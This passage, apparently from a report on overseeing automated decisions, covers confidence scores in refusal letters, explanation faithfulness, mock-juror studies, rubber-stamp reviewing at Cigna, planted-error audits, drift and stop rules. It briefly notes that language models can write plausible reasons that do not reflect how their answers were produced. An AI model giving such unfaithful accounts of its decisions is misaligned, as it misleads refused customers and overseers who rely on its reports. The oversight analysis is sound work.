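Suppose an insurer refuses a claim with a calibrated confidence score of 0.95. The score means there is a 95% chance that refusing is the right decision, but the customer may think it means a 95% chance that she lied. An insurer can be right to refuse an honest claim, such as one that arrives after the deadline.

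The score also mixes evidence about her with the record of other people's claims. A probability of 0.95 corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. To produce that score, the details of her claim must multiply the odds by 19 if half of all similar claims deserve refusal, but by 361 if only one in 20 does. The score is the same in both situations, but the case against her personally is much stronger in the second, so a court needs to see the details of her claim.

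A customer's objection can make the score out of date. In the earlier example, 1,500 of the insurer's high-scoring answers each day were refusals, and 75 of those were wrong. Suppose 60 of the 75 wrongly refused customers object, along with 140 of the other 1,425. Then 30% of the disputed refusals are wrong, compared with 5% of all 1,500. A judge who sees only disputed claims and relies on the 95% score would badly underestimate the chance of error.

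An ensemble's average can hide sharp disagreement among its models, and readers may mistake it for agreement. The report should therefore include how many models agreed.

An organisation with a single model can't see this kind of disagreement, but another model might still have given a different answer. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, note that models with similar overall accuracy can make different predictions about the same person. In their field experiment, college admissions officers reviewed applications alongside a score from one of two such models, chosen at random. The officers' decisions hardly depended on which score they saw. When the insurer refuses a customer's claim automatically, nobody reviews the decision, so the choice of model can determine the outcome.

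### How readers judge a language model's explanation

Organisations increasingly use language models to write their explanations. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether readers can use such an explanation to tell if the answer is right. Each of 301 participants saw 40 answers that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o had given to exam or trivia questions. They saw the model's explanation but not its internal probability, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

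With the models' ordinary explanations, the readers' estimates had a ROC-AUC of 0.59 to 0.60, only slightly better than guessing. The models' internal probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions. The internal probabilities therefore contained information about likely errors that readers did not get from the explanations.

Readers also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The models answered only 50% to 63% of the questions correctly, and readers had no way of knowing that.

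A second experiment varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. For GPT-3.5, the median length was 115 words for the long explanations and 34 for the short ones. The shortest version, typically nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (ROC-AUC was 0.54 for the long version and 0.57 for the shortest). A refusal letter padded with general remarks could therefore discourage a customer from objecting without giving her a better reason to accept the decision.

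The phrases were more useful, because readers were less confident when the phrase expressed uncertainty. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at responses where the phrase matched the model's internal probability, readers' estimates were better calibrated and ranked the answers better. The readers' own answers to the exam questions did not improve, probably because they knew too little to correct the model. A customer is in a better position to correct it, since she often has information about her claim that the model lacks.

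### Words or numbers

Phrases such as "very likely" mean different things to different people. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, therefore gives each phrase a range of probabilities. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, describes a survey with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. People read sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability the authors had in mind. One group could consult a table of definitions, while the other saw the range beside each phrase. The figures show how many estimates fell within the IPCC's range:

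| Phrase | IPCC meaning | Separate table | Range beside the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | Above 90% | 19% | 37% |

Readers generally took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than intended. Printing the range beside the phrase helped most with the two extreme phrases, but even then most estimates fell outside the range.

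Defining a phrase elsewhere in the document helps little if readers don't look at the definition. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that participants in the climate survey opened the table only one time in eight. Wintle's team ran a similar experiment with 924 people, using sentences from American intelligence reports, and measured how much the range each reader had in mind overlapped with the official one. The average overlap was 32% with no definitions and 66% with numbers in brackets after the phrase. A link to a table or a pop-up box made no clear difference. Some people in the brackets group may have just copied the numbers, but that would still mean they had noticed them.

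Experts don't agree on what the words mean either. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports that 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters in a Scottish study took "likely" to mean 50% or less, possibly because even a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche seems high. Fraud investigators might use "likely" in the same way, because fraud is rare. Anyone who uses such a word in a report should put the number right beside it and explain what the number measures.

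### Stated uncertainty and trust

An organisation may fear that admitting uncertainty will cost it trust. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, participants read an official figure, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some also saw a numerical range, and others saw a sentence saying that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. They rated their trust from 1 to 7:

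| Uncertainty shown | Trust in the figure | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Numerical range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Sentence | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Across the four online experiments, giving a range around a figure lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations, and stating explicitly that the figure was uncertain lowered it by 0.55. The range had no detectable effect on trust in the source. In the fifth experiment, on the BBC News website, a range around the unemployment rate had no detectable effect on trust in either the figure or the source.

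The numerical and verbal versions differed in more than format. The range for unemployment stayed within 5% of the estimate, while the sentence set no limits, so readers could imagine a much larger error. The figures also were not part of any decision about the participants. Someone whose insurer has refused a claim may react differently to "we could be wrong". The results are therefore better evidence for showing error ranges in a report to managers or the public than in a refusal letter.

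### Mock jurors and an AI's error rate

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues studied how a court might treat a professional who disagreed with AI. As Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes, more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in one of two invented lawsuits. In each, the patient or the patient's family sued a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. The versions differed in what the AI had found and whether jurors learned its error rate. The radiology news site AuntMinnie, in *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, gives the percentage who sided against the radiologist:

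| Information given to jurors | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Jurors were harsher on a radiologist who had missed something the AI found. Learning the AI's error rate made them more lenient, though the effect was much smaller in the cancer case.

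Bernstein's explanation is that people think AI is almost infallible until they learn its error rate. This fits the version in which half the alarms are false, since a careful radiologist could reasonably reject such an alarm. It fits the 1% version less well, because that figure makes the AI look very reliable. If a tool that rarely misses a bleed also missed this one, the bleed was probably hard to see. The jurors may have used both numbers sensibly.

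Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a follow-up in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the flag. An insurer whose reviewers decide before they see the model's answer should therefore record that first decision. However, the mock jurors only read a short description, while real jurors hear witnesses and discuss the case with each other.

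### Whether the stated reason determined the decision

A reason can be true without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. Researchers test faithfulness in several ways, and the tests can disagree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three of them. Two are easy to apply to a claim:

- sufficiency = score on the whole file − score on the stated reason alone
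- comprehensiveness = score on the whole file − score without the stated reason

A faithful reason should have a low value on the first test and a high value on the second. Suppose a customer's invoice predates her accident and she reported the accident too late. The model's score for refusing is 0.95 on the whole file, 0.93 on the invoice date alone and 0.94 without the invoice date. A report that mentions only the invoice date passes the first test, with a value of 0.02, because the date alone was enough for a refusal. It fails the second, with a value of 0.01, because the model would have refused without the date.

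The right test depends on the claim being reported. "The invoice date was enough for us to refuse" needs the first test, and "we would have paid if the date had been later" needs the second. Shanklin and colleagues likewise argue that an organisation has to justify its choice of test based on the setting. Their example is the notice in which American lenders must give the "principal reasons" for refusing credit.

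An incomplete explanation can lead to a second refusal. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. Their assets are over the limit and they own a suitable home, and either fact alone rules them out. A language model's explanation mentioned only the assets. If the family reduced their assets and applied again, they would be refused because of the home.

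An applicant who is refused for several separate reasons has to deal with all of them to reverse the decision. Arunkumar tested 20 language models on rules for benefits and computer access. Among explanations that fully covered at least one true reason in cases with several, 37% gave the applicant no way to reverse the decision. The leading commercial models did much better, with explanations that could lead to approval in 92% to 99% of such cases. When other models were asked to check whether the reasons were correct, they passed nearly every explanation. A strong model found the failures when Arunkumar asked whether acting on the explanation would reverse the decision.

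The study sampled from all possible combinations of facts and involved no applicants, so these percentages are not estimates for real applicants. It also used fixed rules, so software could work out every reason exactly, which is much harder to do for a model trained on past claims.

Advice on how to qualify next time also assumes that the decision was right. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) points out that someone contesting a decision believes it was wrong, and finds that common explanation methods are of limited value to them. A customer whose garage typed the wrong date needs to know that the insurer relied on that date so that she can prove it wrong. She does not need to change anything about herself. If a person made the final decision, she also needs to know how that person used the model's answer, as *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope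 of Contestability* (2026) notes.

Often the organisation doesn't know why the model gave its answer. A language model asked to write a reason afterwards may give a plausible one that doesn't reflect how the answer was produced. An insurer, for example, can instead have an adjuster look for grounds in the policy and the documents. If the adjuster finds them and makes the decision, the report can give those grounds as the adjuster's reasons and say that the model's are unknown. If the adjuster finds none, the insurer has no reason it can defend and should not refuse the claim on the score alone.

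### Whether to disclose the confidence score

The best argument for disclosing confidence scores is that they can help people challenge decisions. A customer has more cause to object to an automated refusal scored 0.70 than to one scored 0.95. Auditors and courts also need the scores to check whether the organisation applied its threshold and whether its claims about accuracy are true.

The main argument against telling customers the confidence score is that it may convince those who were wrongly refused that the decision was right. On the insurer's figures, 75 such customers a day would receive a letter with the same "95%" as everyone else, and some would give up a good claim because of it.

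Scores also help people cheat. If a fraudster alters an invoice and sees the score for refusal fall from 0.95 to 0.91, he learns that the change helped, even though the insurer still refuses the claim. Without the score, he would learn nothing until a claim succeeded. Specific reasons can help cheats too, but an honest customer can't correct a mistake without them.

Disclosure may also affect the staff. Baird warns that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with an AI, because a disagreement that turns out to be wrong will count against them. Patients then face unnecessary tests and worry. Insurance reviewers who expect a court to read the model's score might become similarly reluctant to disagree with the model.

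Once a reviewer has decided the claim, the score no longer measures how reliable the decision is. The insurer's reviewers are right on 96% of claims, so a letter that reported "57.5% confidence" after a review would be misleading.

The insurer should therefore keep the score in its records and give it to auditors and courts along with the measured error rate for similar answers. It can leave the score out of the standard letter and supply it, with an explanation, to customers who ask.

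### Two letters about one refused claim

Suppose Ms Hale claims $1,840 for damage to her car. She says the accident happened on 14 May, but the repair invoice is dated 12 May. She reported the accident on 20 June, a week after her policy's 30-day limit. The model's answer is "refuse", with a score of 0.95, and an adjuster checks the claim and agrees. A poor letter might read:

> Our AI system assessed your claim as not genuine, with 95% confidence. The analysis covered many factors, including your documents and patterns in similar claims, and showed significant inconsistencies. A specialist has confirmed the result, so it is very likely to be correct. If you disagree, you can contact customer services.

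A better one would be:

> We have refused your claim for $1,840 for two reasons, each of which is enough for a refusal. First, the repair invoice is dated 12 May, but you told us the accident happened on 14 May. Second, you reported the accident on 20 June, after your policy's 30-day limit ended on 13 June. We can pay only if you resolve both. If the invoice date is wrong, please send a correction from the garage or other proof of when the repair took place. If something prevented you from reporting the accident in time, please tell us, because we can waive the limit. A computer model suggested refusing the claim. Our adjuster Daniel Reyes then checked both reasons against your documents and made the decision. We do not know which parts of your file led the model to its answer. We have not concluded that you were dishonest. You can object by replying within 60 days, and a different adjuster,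 who can change the decision, will review your claim. You can also ask for our full record, including the model's score.

The second letter opens with the result. It leaves out "not genuine" because that phrase accuses Ms Hale of fraud, and a late report would justify the refusal even if the accident was real. It also leaves out "95% confidence" and "very likely" because she could read either as a measure of how strong the case against her is.

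The second letter replaces the "wide range of factors", which made the first letter longer and more impressive but gave her no information, with two facts she can check. It gives both reasons because she would be refused again if she sent only a corrected invoice. It also explains what she can do about each one, since she may be able to prove the date wrong but can only ask for an exception to the time limit.

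"A specialist has confirmed the result" could be true even if the specialist only clicked a button. The second letter names the adjuster and states what he checked. The insurer may write this only if he did check it. The letter also states that the model's reasons are unknown, so Ms Hale won't mistake the adjuster's reasons for the model's. Its last paragraph gives her a deadline and a reviewer who can change the result, while the first letter gives only a general contact.

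An auditor or court would need more than the letter. The insurer's record should include the model's version, its answer and score, and the test result that 75 of 1,500 refusals with that score were wrong. It should also include the documents the adjuster saw, the decision he made before seeing the model's answer, and any later change with the reason for it.

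## Checking reviewers and automated decisions after launch

A process that passed its tests before launch can get worse in use. Reviewers fall into habits, customers send in new kinds of claims, and vendors replace their models. An organisation must therefore keep checking its reviewers' decisions and, separately, the decisions that no reviewer sees.

### Why people miss rare errors

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had participants search cluttered pictures for tools, much as airport screeners search bags for weapons. Participants missed 11% of the common targets, 25% of the rarer ones and 52% of the very rare ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal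 items. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Rarity seems to affect professionals too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 old mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, to the daily work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Cancer remained rare, at about 1% of the cases the radiologists read, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a single session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed only 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in daily work. The second session was a laboratory exercise with no real patients, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

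*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.80 standard deviations, but they told targets from other items about as well as when targets were more common. Smaller studies tended to report more extreme results, so the true shift may be smaller. The measured shift was larger when people learned after each case whether they had been right, probably because nearly all of that feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find.

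Rarity can also have the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments in which people sorted items one at a time without feedback. As one category became rarer, people began to include items they would earlier have left out. A moderator who sees fewer threats over time might start to remove rude jokes.

Most of this research is about searching pictures, so its percentages don't apply to claim files. Errors are common in the insurer's queue, where 42.5% of the model's answers are wrong. They are rarer among the high-scoring refusals that a new law might require the insurer to review, where 75 of 1,500 are wrong. If reviewers erred on 4% of those claims, whether or not the model was right, they would confirm three of the wrong refusals and overturn 57 of the right ones.

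Suppose these reviewers get used to confirming refusals, so that they miss 30% of wrong refusals but overturn only 1% of correct ones. Their total errors fall from 60 a day to about 37, but wrong refusals rise from three to about 22. If a wrong refusal costs $1,000 and a wrong payment $200, the daily cost of errors rises from $14,400 to about $25,000, yet an insurer that tracked only overall accuracy would think its reviewers had improved.

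### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

When there are too many cases, reviewers can end up signing decisions without examining them. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, refused some claims. Software checked the test or treatment on each claim against a list of those Cigna accepted for the diagnosis. If it wasn't on the list, a company doctor signed the refusal. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, compared with 50,000 hours at the invented insurer's ten minutes per review.

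Former Cigna doctors said they signed refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one of them said. Every month the doctors received a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

Cigna denied that the process let doctors reject claims without examining them, and said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. The short review times don't prove that the refusals were wrong, since the list may have been right about most of them. But a doctor who doesn't open the file can't notice when the list is wrong. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had to take his claim for a $350 vitamin D test as far as an outside reviewer, who found the test medically necessary.

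Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. The company called the suit baseless and said only a small subset of services went through this kind of review (Hilton, *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*). A federal judge let the suit proceed but dismissed the claims for denied benefits, which the plaintiffs could amend (Bloomberg Government, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead*, 2025). He also dismissed the claims of three plaintiffs because, by Cigna's account, the software had not assessed their cases (Courthouse News). On 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to approve a class of 3 million members (Hoff, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, 2026). None of these steps settles whether the refusals were lawful.

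### Approval and interruption in a coding tool

People who stop approving every step of an automated process may still be monitoring it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines Claude Code, a program that writes and runs software for users, who can approve each action or let it work without asking. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the program more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

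The two trends fit together if experienced users stop checking every action and instead watch for signs of trouble, but there are also more mundane explanations. Anthropic points out that Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, so some of the rise in automatic approval may come from users adjusting the setting to their taste. Users who approve each action can also refuse a bad one without interrupting, so switching to automatic approval could itself lead to more interruptions. Neither figure measures whether users interrupted at the right moments or how many errors they let through.

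### What approval and overturn rates leave out

An organisation can easily count how often its reviewers approve or overturn the model's answers. A high approval rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers are checking the answers properly, because the model may simply be right most of the time. The same ambiguity arises when testing for a real human decision under Article 22.

An ordinary approval rate can also hide very poor work. Suppose three reviewers each see 1,000 claims from the queue, and the model is right on 575 of them:

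| Reviewer | Answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Right answers changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right on 96% of claims | 569 | 17 of 425 | 23 of 575 | 96% |
| Approves 57% at random | 569 | 242 of 425 | 248 of 575 | 51% |
| Approves everything | 1,000 | 425 of 425 | 0 of 575 | 57.5% |

The first two reviewers have the same approval rate, although one of them might as well be tossing a coin.

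The share of decisions overturned on appeal is misleading in another way, because few customers appeal. One Cigna document estimated that 5% of people would appeal a refusal of the kind described above. At that rate, appeals would reverse only 5% of refusals even if every refusal were wrong and every appeal succeeded.

The success rate of appeals can mislead in the opposite direction. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, reports on private Medicare plans in the United States. Patients appealed about 12% of refusals in 2023, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded, so about 10% of all refusals were overturned. Nobody appealed the other 88%, so even if every successful appeal corrected an error, the overall error rate could be anywhere from 10% to 98%. A lawsuit against UnitedHealth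 uses a similar success rate to allege that the company's software is wrong 90% of the time, although the plaintiffs say only about 0.2% of patients appealed. People with a strong case are probably more likely to appeal, so appeals are a poor sample of all refusals.

### Measuring reviewers with known errors

To judge its reviewers, an organisation needs cases for which it knows the right answer. It can then calculate two rates:

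- *False acceptance* is the share of the model's wrong answers that reviewers approve.
- *False correction* is the share of the model's right answers that reviewers change.

In the table above, the first reviewer has a false acceptance rate of 4% and a false correction rate of 4%. The second reviewer's rates are 57% and 43%. Lonkar recommends recording both kinds of mistake, along with the errors that reviewers correct and the unclear cases they pass to someone else. The record should also include the time and reason for each action and any later correction.

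An organisation can get such cases by planting known errors in the queue. It takes old claims whose correct answers are known, changes the names and reference numbers, attaches a wrong answer from the model, and mixes them with real claims. The software has to stop decisions on the planted claims from taking effect, or the insurer might pay an old claim twice. The organisation also has to plant claims with right answers, because otherwise a reviewer who changed every answer would get a perfect score.

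Evans and colleagues did this by hand and suggested the method for routine quality checks. Their radiologists learned that a case was a test only if they tried to file a final abnormal report. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that airports already use, called *threat image projection*. The system adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag and immediately notifies screeners who spot it that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

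Suppose each of the insurer's 83 reviewers gets one planted error per working day. After 20 days the insurer has 1,660 results, but only 20 for each reviewer. The full set is enough to measure a false acceptance rate of 4% to within about one percentage point. But even if all 83 reviewers were equally careful, three or four of them would miss three or more errors by chance, so one bad month is weak evidence against a reviewer. At $6 per review, the planted errors cost about $500 a day, and planting an equal number of correct answers would double that.

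Planted errors may also help reviewers catch real ones, but the evidence is mixed. In an experiment by Becker and colleagues, students looked for a letter T among Ls, and planted Ts with feedback helped them find more of the real ones. When the students had to look for both Ts and Os but only one of the letters was planted, they got no better at finding the other. An insurer that plants only wrong invoice dates might therefore get reviewers who check dates well but still overlook a good excuse for a late report. The insurer also wouldn't learn how often reviewers overlook such excuses.

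Planted errors are better supported as a way to measure reviewers than as a way to improve them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* concludes that inserting known cases did not help screeners find more cancers than having two people screen. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to reduce misses. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms.

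A cheaper remedy may be to let reviewers change their decisions. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) attributes many misses to hasty responses that people correct if they get the chance. The insurer could hold each decision for a few minutes and give the reviewer an "undo" button.

### Second reviews and time per case

Planted cases are copies of old problems. To check work on current claims, the insurer can give some of them to a second reviewer who sees neither the first decision nor the model's answer. An experienced adjuster then settles the disagreements. If two reviewers each err on a share e of claims, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on a share

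d = 2e(1 − e)

If two reviewers each make errors independently on 4% of claims, they disagree on 7.7% of them. A disagreement rate of 15% would imply an error rate of about 8%. This calculation underestimates the error rate when reviewers make the same mistakes, because two people who both misunderstand a policy will agree on the wrong answer. The adjuster should therefore also check some claims on which the reviewers agreed.

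Van Terheyden's appeal shows why the second reviewer needs to be independent. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. A reviewer from outside the company later rejected that reasoning.

Very short review times are a useful warning sign. If a claim file takes at least two minutes to read, a reviewer who decides after five seconds can't have read it all. The insurer should look at the shortest times as well as the average, because a monthly average can hide 50 approvals made in one minute. It should also record whether the reviewer opened the documents. A long review time proves little, since the reviewer may have left the claim open while doing something else. Rewarding speed, as a scorecard of cases cleared tends to do, will make reviews faster without showing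 managers whether they are any good.

### Sampling the automated decisions

None of these checks covers the 6,000 claims a day that the insurer settles without review. About 300 of those decisions are wrong. If the model got worse only on the claims it scores highest, the review queue would look the same as before.

Customers will report some of the errors, mostly mistaken refusals. Of the 300 wrong decisions, 225 are payments, which few customers will report. The other 75 are refusals. If 60 of those customers object, as in the earlier example, complaints will reveal only one error in five.

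The insurer therefore needs the random sample described earlier. Reviewing 1% of its automated decisions gives 60 claims a day, or 600 after ten days. If 5% of the sampled decisions are wrong, the standard error, which measures how much the result varies by chance, is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 600) = 0.009

The standard error is 0.9 percentage points. If the true error rate were 5%, the sample's error rate would rarely exceed 6.8%, which is two standard errors higher. The insurer can therefore notice a rise to 7%, the highest error rate at which automation is still worthwhile under its cost rule.

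The insurer could raise an alarm at 41 errors in 600 claims. It would then get a false alarm in about one ten-day period in 40. But if the true rate had risen to 7%, the alarm would go off in only about 60% of ten-day periods, because a sample can by chance contain fewer errors than the true rate would suggest. Meanwhile, the 120 extra errors would cost $24,000 a day. Doubling the sample would add $360 a day in review costs and raise the chance of detecting the increase within ten days to over 80%.

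Larger failures show up sooner. With an error rate of 5%, a daily sample of 60 contains eight or more errors on about one day in 100. If the rate rises to 20%, the sample contains that many on more than nine days in ten.

Small groups need their own samples. Only about ten of the 60 claims checked each day will be travel claims, so after ten days the standard error of their estimated error rate is still 2.2 percentage points. The insurer could instead check 30 motor and 30 travel claims a day, but it would then have to weight each group's result by its share of all automated claims to get the overall error rate.

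### Wrong and missing labels

An audit is only as good as the answers it treats as correct. Suppose the insurer's ordinary reviewers check the sample and are wrong on 4% of claims. If t is the true error rate of the automated decisions and e is the reviewers' error rate, the audit will report

observed error rate = t(1 − e) + (1 − t)e

If the true error rate t is 5% and the reviewers' error rate e is 4%, reviewers will report errors in 8.6% of decisions. Nearly half of those reported errors are the reviewers' mistakes, so the insurer might shut down a process that is working as intended.

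The insurer can avoid most of this by sending disputed claims, about five of the 60 each day, to an experienced adjuster. If the adjuster is always right, the observed rate falls to 4.8%. The remaining gap comes from errors that the reviewers accepted.

The reviewers who check the sample should not see the model's answer. If they approved whatever they saw, the audit would find no errors. Retraining or recalibrating a model on past review decisions creates the same problem. Where reviewers accepted the model's mistakes, those mistakes are counted as correct answers, and the new score may predict what reviewers will accept instead of what is correct.

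Often the right answer becomes known late or never. An insurer may discover a fraud a year after paying the claim, and a bank that refuses a loan won't learn whether the applicant would have repaid it. If the insurer counted only claims with known outcomes, most of them would be claims that had been disputed or investigated. It should first pick claims to audit at random, then try to establish the right answer for each one and report those where it can't. If 30 of 600 decisions are wrong and another 30 remain unclear, the error rate in the sample is between 5% and 10%.

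### When the cases change

*Data drift* is a change over time in the cases a model receives or in the right answers to them. Some drift is visible without labels. If travel claims double after a holiday, the insurer can see it in the mix of claims and probably in its coverage.

Other changes do not affect the scores. Suppose the insurer extends its time limit for reporting an accident from 30 days to 60, but nobody updates the model. The model will still refuse claims reported 40 days after an accident, with a confidence score of 0.95. The claims, the scores and the length of the queue all look normal, so the insurer can detect the problem only by checking decisions against the new policy.

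A new kind of case needs its own threshold, because a model can return a high score even for cases unlike any in its training data. For Alves and Vermeersch's best score, coverage at 95% accuracy fell by two-thirds on new datasets. If the insurer starts to cover bicycles, it should send every bicycle claim to a reviewer at first. It can begin to automate them once it has enough labelled bicycle claims to choose a threshold on some and test it on the rest.

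### Retesting a new model version

A more accurate model can make the process worse if the threshold stays the same. Suppose a new version is right on 84% of the insurer's claims instead of 80%. It scores 6,000 claims at 0.97, of which 96% are right, and 4,000 at 0.94, of which only 66% are right:

| Model and threshold | Claims reviewed | Errors left | Total cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, 0.93 | 4,000 | 460 | $116,000 |
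| New model, 0.93 | 0 | 1,600 | $320,000 |
| New model, 0.95 | 4,000 | 400 | $104,000 |

The better model nearly triples the daily cost with the old threshold, because none of its overconfident answers go to review. It saves $12,000 a day with a new threshold.

Chatrath and colleagues set out a procedure for such a change. The organisation uses one set of cases to find the cheapest review rule that meets its accuracy target, then tests that rule, unchanged, on different cases. If no rule meets the target, the organisation should not use the model for that work under any of the rules it considered. It can compare rules using stored answers if people review only finished work. If people can step in partway through, it has to run or simulate the cases again, because this changes what the model does next.

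The insurer can also run the new version alongside the old one for a few weeks without acting on its answers. Lonkar's design then introduces the new version in stages. When a vendor hosts the model, the insurer should have the version recorded with every decision and insist on notice of changes, so that it knows when to retest.

Reviewers also need to be tested again when the model improves. Errors become rarer among the answers they see, which could make them more inclined to approve the errors that remain. Their old false acceptance rate may then understate how often they approve wrong answers.

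### When to stop automating

The insurer should decide before launch which signs will make it stop, because a manager facing a growing queue will be tempted to explain them away. For its claims, the list might be:

| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| At least 41 errors in ten days of audits, or eight in one day | Stop all automatic decisions until the insurer finds the cause |
| An error rate clearly above 7% for one kind of claim | Send all claims of that kind to reviewers |
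| Coverage jumps from 60% to 70% with no known cause | Hold the additional claims and audit a larger sample |
| Someone has changed the model, the claim form or the policy without a retest | Stop automating the claims affected |
| Scores, version numbers or audit results are missing | Stop until the insurer can check its decisions again |

If reviewers' false acceptance rate rises, the insurer should first find out whether reviewers have too little time, poor information or a reason to avoid disagreeing with the model. It should not respond by stopping automation, because that would send even more claims to people who are already missing errors.

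Stopping automated decisions also takes staff, because reviewing all 10,000 claims a day would require about 208 people and the insurer has 83. Without a plan, 6,000 claims would join the backlog every day. The insurer could return to the previous version of the model if it still passes a test on recent claims. It could also keep paying small claims automatically and hold refusals until a reviewer is free, accepting some wrong payments to avoid wrongly refusing customers. Someone on duty needs the authority to make the switch without waiting for a meeting.
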